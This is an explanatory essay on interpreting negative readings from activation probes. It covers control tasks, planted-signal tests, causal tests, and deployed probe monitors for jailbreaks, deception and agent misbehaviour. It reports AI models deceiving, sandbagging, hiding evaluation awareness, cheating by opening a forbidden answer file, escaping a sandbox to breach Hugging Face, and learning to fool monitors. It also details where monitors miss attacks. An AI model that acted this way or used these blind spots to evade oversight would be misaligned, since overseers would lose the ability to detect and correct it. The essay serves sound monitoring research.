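Another of the models steered customers towards a fictional company, but only when its system prompt listed the user as enterprise-tier. At a 2% false-positive rate, the probe caught 94% of the model's denials to enterprise users and 2% of those to free users. The researchers suggest that the persona the model adopts with free users may not "believe" it has the goal. If so, the low scores for those replies were correct, as they are for a sleeper agent whose prompt lacks the trigger.

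## Checks that show whether a failed probe could have succeeded

A probe's failure to find a concept is evidence of absence only if the probe would probably have found the concept had it been there. The best-known check on probes guards against the opposite mistake, in which a probe appears to find a concept that the model doesn't encode.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether an accurate probe reads a concept from the activations or merely learns it from the labels. They fitted probes to ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They then built a control task by drawing a random tag for every distinct word, so that "cat" might always count as a verb, and fitted a new probe of the same design to those tags. A probe can learn the random tags only by recognising each word and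 memorising its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

They did the same for the harder task of finding the word that each word in a sentence grammatically depends on. The bilinear probe in the table is the linear probe's counterpart for pairs of words.

| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
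| Part of speech | Neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Dependency | Bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Dependency | Neural network, two hidden layers | 93.9% | 92.0% | 1.9 |

For parts of speech, cutting the one-layer network from 1,000 hidden units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only a tenth of a point. For dependencies, choosing the more selective probe would have nearly doubled the errors. That tradeoff is reasonable for avoiding false claims of presence, but it increases the risk of missing a concept that is present. In Othello-GPT, for example, the weaker probe failed to recover the black-and-white board and the stronger one succeeded.

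Pimentel and colleagues reject the preference for weak probes. They argue that if probing estimates mutual information, every probe gives a lower bound on it, and the most accurate probe gives the tightest bound. They see no difference between a probe learning the task and the activations encoding it. They also question penalising memorisation, since it is part of knowing a language.

Low selectivity isn't evidence that a concept is absent either. Barez and colleagues take it to mean that we can't tell what the probe used. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) got near-zero selectivity when they probed BERT for relations between quantifiers such as "every" and "no", because there are so few of these words that a probe can easily memorise a random label for each combination. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy also depends on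 the activations, not just the probe. Control accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with a random one. Making words easy to identify therefore lowers a layer's selectivity.

For an auditor who wants to certify absence, a miss is worse than a false alarm, because further tests can correct a false alarm. The auditor should therefore use the strongest probe that works on held-out data, as Pimentel and colleagues argue. Keeping every word or fact in the training data out of the test data controls for memorisation without weakening the probe. For example, memorising "Lisbon is in Norway" does not help a probe classify statements about other cities.

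Shuffling labels can rule out particular shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations lead to success on a task. Success rates differ between token positions, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and fitted control probes to the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

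Choosing the strongest probe still leaves open which probes to consider. *Conditional probing* states that the reasons for choosing a probe family must come from outside the theory. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) also accounts for the amount of data. It measures the information available to an agent with limited background knowledge and finite data, so processing a sentence can increase that information. On this account, a failed probe is evidence only about learners with similar knowledge and data.

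### Planting a signal of known strength

A positive control measures directly how sensitive a probe is. The auditor adds an artificial signal to the activations and finds the weakest one that the probe detects. Suppose linear probes for falsehood have failed on the 4,096-dimensional activations. The auditor can then proceed as follows:

1. Set the truth labels aside and flip a coin for each statement.
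2. Choose a direction and measure the standard deviation σ of the activations along it.
3. Move each "heads" activation by Δσ/2 along the direction and each "tails" activation by the same distance the other way. The two groups now differ by about Δ standard deviations.
4. Repeat the entire original search on the altered activations, with the same number of training statements, fitting method and settings, and record whether it reports a finding.
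5. Start with Δ = 0, to check the false-alarm rate, then raise Δ until the search finds nearly every planted signal. Use new coin flips and a new direction each time.

If the search finds 59 out of 59 signals of a given strength, the auditor can be 95% confident that the search misses at most 5% of such signals.

When activations vary equally in all directions, the earlier formula for the accuracy lost in estimating a direction predicts the outcome. Suppose the auditor fits a difference of means, tests it on 1,000 new statements and reports a finding if accuracy exceeds 52.6%, a threshold that guessing passes about 5% of the time. The fitted probe needs a true accuracy of about 55.2% to pass in 95% of runs. The table shows how strong a planted signal must be for the probe to reach that accuracy.

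| Training statements | Weakest Δ found in 95% of runs | Best possible accuracy at that Δ | Best possible AUROC at that Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.05 | 70% | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 0.61 | 62% | 0.67 |
| 100,000 | 0.38 | 58% | 0.61 |

A null result from 1,000 training statements therefore cannot rule out a direction with an AUROC of up to about 0.77. No row in the table would let an auditor certify that no linear classifier exceeds 0.55, as in the first section's example. Even an auditor who already knew the best direction would need about 2,200 statements for that test instead of 1,000.

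A difference-of-means probe can find a signal planted along a high-variance direction in the activations and miss an equally separable one planted along a low-variance direction. An auditor who planted signals only along high-variance directions would therefore greatly overestimate the search's sensitivity. It is safer to plant signals along both kinds of direction and report the weaker result.

If a probe finds a concept planted as a simple shift in the activations, that supports a null result only for concepts that the layer stores as simple shifts. If the auditor instead plants two independent signals and labels each statement by whether they agree, a linear probe should miss the concept however strong the signals are.

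A planted signal is also artificial, because the auditor adds it after the model has run. The auditor can complement this test by inducing the real concept and checking whether the probe responds. The blue team in the sandbagging game did this by telling each model to underperform.

### Trying richer probes in order

If a linear probe fails its positive control, or passes but the auditor suspects a more complicated encoding, the next step is to try other decoders. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tried three in sequence on 72 pairings of six language models with 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or giving a word's first letter.

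Nadaf first showed that the models could be steered. For each task, he took the average activation for prompts with 15 worked examples and subtracted the average for bare prompts, which had no examples. Adding a multiple of this difference, called a function vector, to the activation for a bare prompt often made the model do the task. He then tried to decode the correct answer from the unsteered activations for bare prompts. He counted decoding as successful if the answer's first token was among the decoder's top ten predictions in more than 10% of cases at some layer.

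| First decoder to succeed | What it was trained on | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own output layer, applied early (the "logit lens") | Nothing new | 61 |
| The output layer, after rescaling and shifting each entry (a "tuned lens") | The model's final-layer activations | 1 |
| A small neural network | Correct answers | 5 |
| None | | 5 |

The breakdown isn't entirely consistent, because Nadaf lists one pair (first letters on an instruction-tuned Llama model) under both the tuned lens and the neural network.

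The neural network succeeded most clearly at identifying first letters on an instruction-tuned Gemma model. The correct letter was among its top ten guesses 91% of the time, compared with 8% for either lens and 35% for a network fitted to shuffled labels. This doesn't show that only a nonlinear probe can find the concept, because neither lens is a linear probe trained on the task. The logit lens isn't trained at all, and the tuned lens is trained only to imitate the final layer. A linear probe fitted to the correct answers might have succeeded on some of the pairs where only the neural network did.

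The five pairs on which every decoder failed are weaker evidence of absence than they seem. Three of them are about the typical colour of an object, and there are so few common colours that ten guesses nearly always include the right one. On all six models, the neural network scored 82% to 88% on this task, but the control network did at least as well, at 88% to 99%. Because of the control, Nadaf correctly did not count these scores as successful decoding. However, a test on which an uninformed guesser scores 88% is unlikely to show that the colour is present, even if it is. In another of the five pairs, about synonyms, the network had only about 70 distinct words to learn from.

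Researchers usually pick a small neural network because it is convenient. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give an argument for a particular sequence of nonlinear probes instead:

1. Suppose two models always produce the same output scores. Under standard assumptions, their final-layer activations differ only by an invertible affine map, which can stretch, rotate, skew and shift the space but loses no information.
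2. A probe family used for claims about information should therefore not depend on which of these coordinate systems a model happens to use. For every probe in the family, the version translated into the other coordinates must be in it too. Otherwise a concept could seem accessible in one model and inaccessible in the other.
3. The family should also be shallow, which they define as consisting of all weighted sums of a finite set of functions.
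4. The only families that meet both requirements, apart from the trivial one that contains only zero, are the polynomials up to some fixed degree.

A linear probe is a polynomial of degree 1. A quadratic probe adds squares and products of pairs of activation entries, which is enough to detect whether two ±1 features agree. When Lee and Kondor hid two such features in 64 dimensions, a linear probe had a balanced accuracy of 50.1%, and a quadratic probe made no errors. They also tested labels that alternate around a circle and found that 2N points require a polynomial of degree N. If a model placed the twelve months on a perfect circle, a probe for odd-numbered months would need degree 6, so an auditor who stopped at degree 5 would miss them.

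In 4,096 dimensions, a full quadratic probe has about 8.4 million coefficients, so it needs far more data than a linear one. Lee and Kondor reduce this to about 12,000 weights by using only one product of two weighted sums, plus a linear part. They tested this approach on detecting whether a subject and verb agree in number, using the scores of 30 linear probes at each of the two words as inputs. On the largest model they tested, the AUROC was 0.755 for a linear combination of those scores, 0.872 for the full quadratic and 0.955 for the single product. The full quadratic can represent any such product, but it overfitted, with an AUROC of at least 0.995 on its training data. A more flexible type of probe can therefore detect a concept less well than a restricted version of it, so an auditor should run the planted-signal test separately for each type.

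Lee and Kondor prove the affine relationship only for the final layer and leave open whether it holds in the middle layers, where auditors often probe. The uniqueness result also depends heavily on the definition of "shallow". An affine map also preserves the form of a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width, but the theorem excludes such networks because the sum of two of them generally needs more hidden units. The argument therefore supports trying quadratic probes after linear ones, but it doesn't justify distrusting a neural network probe that works on held-out data.

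### Why causal tests answer a different question

In a causal test, researchers change the activations and observe the output. They may remove a direction (ablation), add one (steering) or swap in the activation from another input. Geiger and colleagues use a three-neuron network to show why the result can differ from a probe's. The network adds three numbers, i, j and k.

| Neuron | What it computes | Weight in the output |
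|---|---|---|
| A | i + j | 0 |
| B | i + j + k | 1 |
| C | k | 0 |

In a network that adds three inputs, i, j and k, a probe on neuron A recovers i + j without error, but the output does not depend on that neuron. Geiger and colleagues show this with an interchange intervention. They run the network on (1, 2, 3) and replace neuron A's value with the one it has for (4, 5, 6). If the network added k to the value in neuron A, the output would be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, but it stays at 6.

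Steering can succeed where there is nothing to decode, as a small change to the example shows. If neuron A has input weights of zero and an output weight of 1, its activation is zero for every input. No probe of any kind can learn anything from it, but adding 5 to it raises the output by 5. Successful steering therefore shows that later layers respond to a change at that point, but not that the model makes such a change itself.

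In Nadaf's experiments, steering worked best in early layers, while the logit lens could usually read answers only in late ones. When he passed the function vectors through the output layer, they produced incoherent lists of tokens, not answers. He concludes that the vectors act as instructions, such as "name the capital", which later layers carry out. If so, the answers for his five undecodable pairs may not have been anywhere in the unsteered activations, and the decoders' negative results may have been correct.

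When a probe has failed, interchange interventions are more useful to an auditor than interventions that need a direction from the probe. The auditor can replace the activation for "Lisbon is in Portugal" with the one for "Lisbon is in Norway" and see whether the model's judgement of the statement changes. If it does, the two activations differ in a way that the model uses. But that difference could be the country's name, so the auditor needs many pairs in which only the statement's truth consistently changes.

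### Accurate probes for the wrong concept

A probe can pass a held-out test and still miss the concept in cases that matter, because it has learned something correlated with it, as Kumar and colleagues showed for maximum-margin probes. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how well a probe can do without ever seeing the concept. They worked with ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object, such as cars and horses. For each object:

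1. They fitted a standard linear probe to 50 images with the object and 50 without.
2. They ran it on further images without the object and collected 50 that it wrongly flagged.
3. They fitted a second probe to distinguish those 50 false positives from ordinary images without the object.
4. They tested both probes on whether the object was present in new images.

The standard probes averaged 81% accuracy, and the probes trained without the object averaged 74%. The average cosine similarity between the directions of the two kinds of probe was 0.62, where 1 means identical directions. For comparison, the similarity between probes for "sink" and "toilet", which tend to appear in the same rooms, was 0.44.

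Some of that similarity comes from the design, because the second probe was trained on images selected using the standard one. Some false positives may also share the object's real features because they show something closely related, such as a truck instead of a car. But the images that most strongly activated the standard "car" probe also contained roads, buildings and vegetation. The probe might therefore give a low score just because there is no road, and miss a car parked indoors. A positive control made of ordinary street photographs wouldn't reveal this.

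The probes partly captured their concepts. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues moved activations along the "dog" direction, the network's scores for dog breeds rose about 70% of the time, compared with about half the time for most other classes. They recommend testing where in an image a probe responds, as well as how often it is right. For an auditor of language models, the nearest equivalent is a test set that separates the concept from the features that usually accompany it, with examples such as lies told in a plain tone and honest statements by villains.

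### How much access, data and compute an auditor needs

Even a well-designed probe can fail because the auditor had too few resources. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a way to check for this in advance. A researcher who has full access to some models and knows the right answers repeats the same audit while varying the access to the model's internals, the number of labelled examples and the size of the probe. Plotting the results shows which combinations give the same performance, and therefore whether more of one resource can compensate for less of another. The measured performance is a lower bound, because a better method might achieve more with the same resources.

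In one of three test cases, an auditor had to detect whether a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. When the auditor could see only the model's yes-or-no prediction, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the amount of data or the size of the probe. A null result from this audit would be no evidence of the developer's honesty, because the audit could not have detected the manipulation. Access to the model's raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, and access to the last hidden layer added another 0.06.

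Another case was lie detection in four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers used replies from *Liars' Bench* in which a system prompt had instructed the model to be truthful or to deceive, and they tested the probes on statements not used for training. The probes were small neural networks that received the question and the reply but not the system prompt. The table gives the average AUROC.

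| Labelled transcripts | Hidden layers available | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | None | 0.90 |
| 100 | One | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | One | 0.98 |

The hidden layer closest to the output provided nearly all the benefit of access, and each further layer added 0.01 or less to the AUROC. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. On average, access to a single layer helped more than a thirtyfold increase in data. The relative benefit of access and data varied between models. Without internal access, the AUROC ranged from 0.78 on Mistral to 0.91 on Gemma. On Mistral, deeper layers kept helping, and more data could make up for missing access.

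Resources that are enough to detect one kind of lie may not be enough to detect another. With all the data and full access, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.99 on instructed lies but only 0.67 on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on. They did worst on lies in which the model, under pressure to prevent harm, chose a different answer than it normally would. On these, the AUROC was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than chance.

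More training data lowered the average AUROC on unfamiliar lies by 0.015 to 0.028 at every level of hidden-layer access. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes became more specialised in the lies they were trained on. An auditor who used instructed lies as the positive control would therefore have seen sensitivity improve with every batch of transcripts, while the probe became slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar lies.

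## Negative probe readings in deployed monitors and safety audits

Some AI developers now run probes on live traffic, mainly because probes need little extra computation when the monitored model has already computed the activations. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tested probes for detecting conversations likely to lead to significant harm. They performed about as well as medium-sized language models doing the same job, with roughly a millionth of the computation. To keep that saving, an operator has to accept most low scores without a second check.

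### Google's probes for cyberattack requests

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. The miss rates below come from research probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the deployed probes may have different rates.

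The researchers chose each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted average of its error rates on validation data. The weights were 50 for the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts, 5 for the miss rate on attacks, and 2 for the false-alarm rate on harmless security questions. Since attacks are rare, even a small false-alarm rate would affect many ordinary users. The weights therefore favour a threshold that lets some attacks through.

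The table gives the share of attacks missed. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards.

| Kind of attack | Linear probe, averaged over tokens | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Request inside a very long prompt | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversation that turns harmful over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
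| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attack rewritten as a story | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe missed nearly every attack in long prompts because it averaged scores over all tokens, so a short harmful request barely changed the result. Suppose a harmful request takes up 100 tokens that score +10 each, and the other 899,900 tokens are harmless code that score −1 each. The average is −0.999, compared with −1 for the code alone.

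Kramár and colleagues also tried a linear probe that they fitted in the same way but scored by the highest value of a running average over recent tokens. This probe missed only 1.7% of the attacks in long prompts, so the activations contained the evidence. But it flagged 14% of harmless long prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The selected probe, which is nonlinear, takes weighted averages over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest. It flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts and 11% of the harmless conversations.

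For the last row, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro turn each attack into a natural-looking story, and used another model to check that the story still drew a harmful response. The selected probe missed more than 40% of these stories. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence.

They also tested a cascade with two thresholds. Prompts that score below the lower threshold pass, those above the upper threshold raise an alarm, and Gemini decides the rest. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini gave a lower overall error than either the probe or Gemini alone, although the error bars were wide.

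### Anthropic's classifier safeguards

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the version of Anthropic's system that monitors Claude Sonnet 4.5 for jailbreaks that extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange while the model writes its reply. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

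Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic for a month. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The probe's threshold is lenient because escalation doesn't block the user.

The closest figure to a miss rate comes from a test on about 7,000 saved jailbreak attempts. Cunningham and colleagues fitted a linear probe to all layers of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, and set its threshold to refuse 0.1% of conversations in a public collection of ordinary chats. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. None of the people who wrote these attacks had contributed to the training data, but the researchers cut exchanges to 20,000 tokens, far shorter than the prompts that defeated Google's averaging probe. They also counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point in the reply, which they note may understate the success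 rate.

The researchers also paid people to attack the full system. In about 198,000 attempts, the attackers found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Attackers found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the previous generation of safeguards. At that rate, 198,000 independent attempts would produce one vulnerability or none about 12% of the time, so the count alone is modest evidence of improvement. Because the count measures the whole system, it doesn't give the probe's own miss rate.

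In both companies' cascades, the second check cannot catch an attack that the probe scores too low to escalate. If the probe misses 5% of attacks at the escalation threshold, the system misses at least 5%. If two monitors each catch 80% of attacks and make independent errors, they catch 96% when both check every input and either can raise an alarm. They catch only 64% when the second checks just what the first escalates and both must flag an attack to raise an alarm. Operators compensate by lowering the first threshold so that more inputs are escalated, as Anthropic did.

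Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores were less correlated with a text-based classifier's scores than two text-based classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier therefore helped more than combining two classifiers. A cascade gets this benefit only for the exchanges it escalates.

### OpenAI's random checks on unflagged traffic

In October 2026, OpenAI described a system that monitors its own models for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. The first of its four layers consists of probes, which OpenAI tuned to catch as many cases as possible, even if that meant more false alarms. When a probe flags an agent, a language model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, and two further layers investigate anything it marks as suspicious.

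OpenAI also sends this reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, the company does this because it is still evaluating whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment. Some of its most sensitive traffic goes straight to the reviewer, without relying on the probes. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* reports that this includes the largest reinforcement learning runs and OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent.

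Randomly sampling unflagged traffic is better for estimating how many cases were missed than for catching them, because each missed case has a 95% chance of being left out of the sample. If the reviewer finds no missed cases in the sample, the unflagged traffic could still contain up to 58 of them, at 95% confidence, regardless of its size. This assumes that the reviewer recognises every case it reads. If it recognises only 80% of them, the bound rises to 73.

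OpenAI also replayed the agents' behaviour from July 2026, when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The current monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Diario TI points out that this is OpenAI's own reconstruction and that no independent validation has been published. The result also covers several layers together, so it doesn't show how often a low probe score is wrong.

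### What one negative reading is worth

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a concept is present after a negative reading. Write π for the probability beforehand, r for the probe's recall and f for its false-alarm rate. Then

P(present | negative) = π(1 − r) / (π(1 − r) + (1 − π)(1 − f)).

With a 10% prior, 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, the probability that a negative reading is wrong is 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.891), or about 0.6%. The table applies the same prior to the Gemini research probes, using false-alarm rates for ordinary traffic of similar length.

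| Probe and kind of attack | Recall | False alarms | Probability after a negative reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe, request inside a very long prompt | 97.0% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Selected probe, short prompt | 91.4% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Selected probe, attack rewritten as a story | 57.5% | 0.7% | 4.5% |
| Averaging linear probe, request inside a very long prompt | 0.9% | 0.5% | 10.0% |

In the last row, the negative reading is uninformative, even though the same probe caught 86% of attacks in short prompts. How informative a negative reading is depends on the kind of case the auditor is worried about, and an average recall over several kinds can hide this.

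How much a negative reading lowers the probability that a transcript is dishonest also depends on whether false alarms are counted per turn or per transcript. Zhang and colleagues measured 56.8% recall at a 2% false-alarm rate. If that rate applied to whole transcripts, a negative reading would lower a 10% prior to 4.7%. But the rate is per turn. If about 28% of honest transcripts raise at least one false alarm, as estimated earlier, the probability falls only to 6.2%. At their threshold for 1% false alarms, it falls from 10% to 9.6%.

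The meaning of a negative reading also depends on how the concept was labeled. Zhang and colleagues label a report deceptive if it misleads the user about what the execution record shows, whatever the agent intended. A negative reading from their probe is therefore evidence that the report was accurate, but it provides little evidence about the agent's motives.

A prior of 10% is reasonable for an auditor who has some reason to suspect a model, but it is far too high for a single prompt in ordinary traffic. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, every attack is of the rewritten kind, and Google's selected probe misses 42% of them. A prompt that the probe doesn't flag then has about a one in 23,000 chance of being an attack. An operator could truthfully report that figure despite the probe's high miss rate, because the figure is low mostly due to the rarity of attacks.

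### Why repeated readings don't multiply

An auditor will usually have thousands of negative readings from the same model. If the probe has 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, each negative reading multiplies the odds that the concept is present by 0.05/0.99, or about 0.05. Ten independent negative readings would lower a 10% prior probability to about one in 80 trillion.

This calculation is wrong if the misses have a common cause. Suppose that about 5% of deceptive models represent deception along a direction that has no weight in the probe, and that the probe works perfectly on the rest. On that 5%, the probe gives positive readings only as often as it does on honest models. The first negative reading lowers the probability of deception to about 0.6%, because it rules out the deceptive models on which the probe works. Another thousand negative readings leave it at 0.6%, because the remaining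 deceptive models are as likely to produce them as honest models are.

The same problem arises if the auditor uses five probes trained on the same data, layer and labels, because they may all rely on the same feature and make the same errors. More varied checks help to the extent they fail for different reasons. An auditor can test this by measuring how often two methods miss the same confirmed cases, which is more informative than how often they agree on ordinary traffic.

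Even if the probe's errors are independent, an auditor may need many conversations because the concept may rarely be present. Suppose a deceptive model deceives in one conversation in a thousand, and the probe catches 95% of those. An auditor who starts with a 10% probability that the model is deceptive needs about 2,500 ordinary conversations without a confirmed detection to lower it to 1%. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the auditor must also investigate about 25 false alarms. If the model is a sleeper agent and its trigger is missing from the sample, no number of conversations is enough.

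### Looking for concepts that nobody labelled

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a method that needs no labels for the concept it finds. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the method, which trains two copies of the model under study. One learns to turn an activation into a short text, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. The researchers first train both on summaries of what the model was reading, then reward them for accurate reconstruction. The trained systems recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

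The texts can suggest explanations that an auditor wouldn't think to build a probe for. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the texts suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

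They also found unvoiced evaluation awareness. The texts often indicated that Opus 4.6 suspected a test when its reply didn't mention one. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, reports this for 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and under 1% of real conversations. In the audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, the method revealed unvoiced reasoning about how the model's work would be graded.

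Because no one can check these readings against what the model suspected, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the readings varied as expected. Suspicion appeared more often on evaluations than in real traffic, and less often after the researchers rewrote evaluations to be more realistic. They conclude that the method can identify unvoiced evaluation awareness.

That conclusion doesn't extend to texts that don't mention suspicion. Suppose the model suspected a test on half of the coding problems, and the method detected this on 26% of all the problems, with no false alarms. The model would then have been suspicious on 32% of the problems whose texts showed no suspicion. The method would produce the same 26% figure if it missed nothing and the model suspected a test on only 26% of the problems.

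The training objective gives a reason to expect omissions. The simplest case from the earlier sections has 4,096 uncorrelated directions of equal variance and two equally common classes whose means are four standard deviations apart. A linear probe can separate these classes with a 2.3% error rate. But the difference between them accounts for about 0.1% of the total variance, so leaving it out of the text barely increases the reconstruction error. In real activations, the variance differs across directions, so this share can be larger or smaller.

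Texts can also contain false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that details are often wrong even when the general theme is right. For example, a text may name a particular king when the passage mentions only his dynasty. Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Because of such errors, the researchers checked the audit findings with other methods, including changing the prompts and inspecting the training data. An auditor can check a finding this way, but has nothing to follow up if a concept never appears in the texts.

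### The dispute over probes in safety arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Developers could cite probes in a safety case either as a safeguard that lowers risk or as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous trait.

The argument for using probes as a safeguard is that they need little compute and add information to other monitors. Kramár and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues both found that combining a probe with a language model gave better results than either alone, with a small fraction of the compute the language model needs. Hollinsworth and colleagues, whose probes beat text-based monitors at detecting sabotage, encourage developers of the most capable models to deploy probes. A probe doesn't have to catch every attack to be useful. If it catches half of the attacks that other layers miss, it halves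 the number that succeed, and repeated testing can show whether it still catches that share.

To cite a negative reading as evidence that a model isn't deceptive, an auditor needs to know how often the probe misses deception in similar models. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda doubt that researchers have enough confirmed cases of deception to measure that rate, and Barez and colleagues warn against treating a probe's failure as proof of absence. Zhang and colleagues, who train probes themselves, cite published warnings against treating a probe's score as direct access to a model's beliefs.

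These positions are more compatible than they look. Chughtai and Nanda also worked on the Gemini probes. Security experts can read a prompt and say whether it asks for an attack, so Google can measure the share of known attacks that its probe misses. Deception is harder to label, because nobody can tell from a model's reply with the same confidence whether the model was trying to deceive. The main disagreement is therefore about how well a miss rate measured on planted or instructed deception predicts the miss rate on deception that nobody planted. The experiments in the previous sections suggest that it is often a poor predictor.

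The newer practice of using probes to train models as well as to monitor them could weaken negative readings further. Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (2026), reports that Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, tried this on models solving maths puzzles. The models had access to a file of answers but were told not to open it. Under ordinary training, they learned to open it almost every time. Goodfire added a penalty based on a probe's score, and says that its technique sharply reduces cheating. The company has tested the technique only on models about 1/300th the size of the largest ones.

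A model could lower its probe score by no longer cheating, or by cheating with activations that the probe doesn't detect. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Goodfire's Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath discuss the concern that models will learn to fool their monitors. Both accept that the concern is serious but think the approach is worth pursuing.

Training against a probe can improve a model while making the probe's negative readings less reliable. Suppose a model cheats on half of its tasks, and the probe catches 95% of the cheating and falsely flags 1% of the tasks without cheating. After a negative reading, the probability of cheating is 4.8%. Now suppose training cuts cheating to 10% of tasks, but the probe catches only 20% of what remains, with the same false-alarm rate. The probability of cheating after a negative reading rises to 8.2%. In the puzzle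 experiment, researchers could discover this by checking whether the model opened the file, but they have no comparable record of whether a model meant to deceive.
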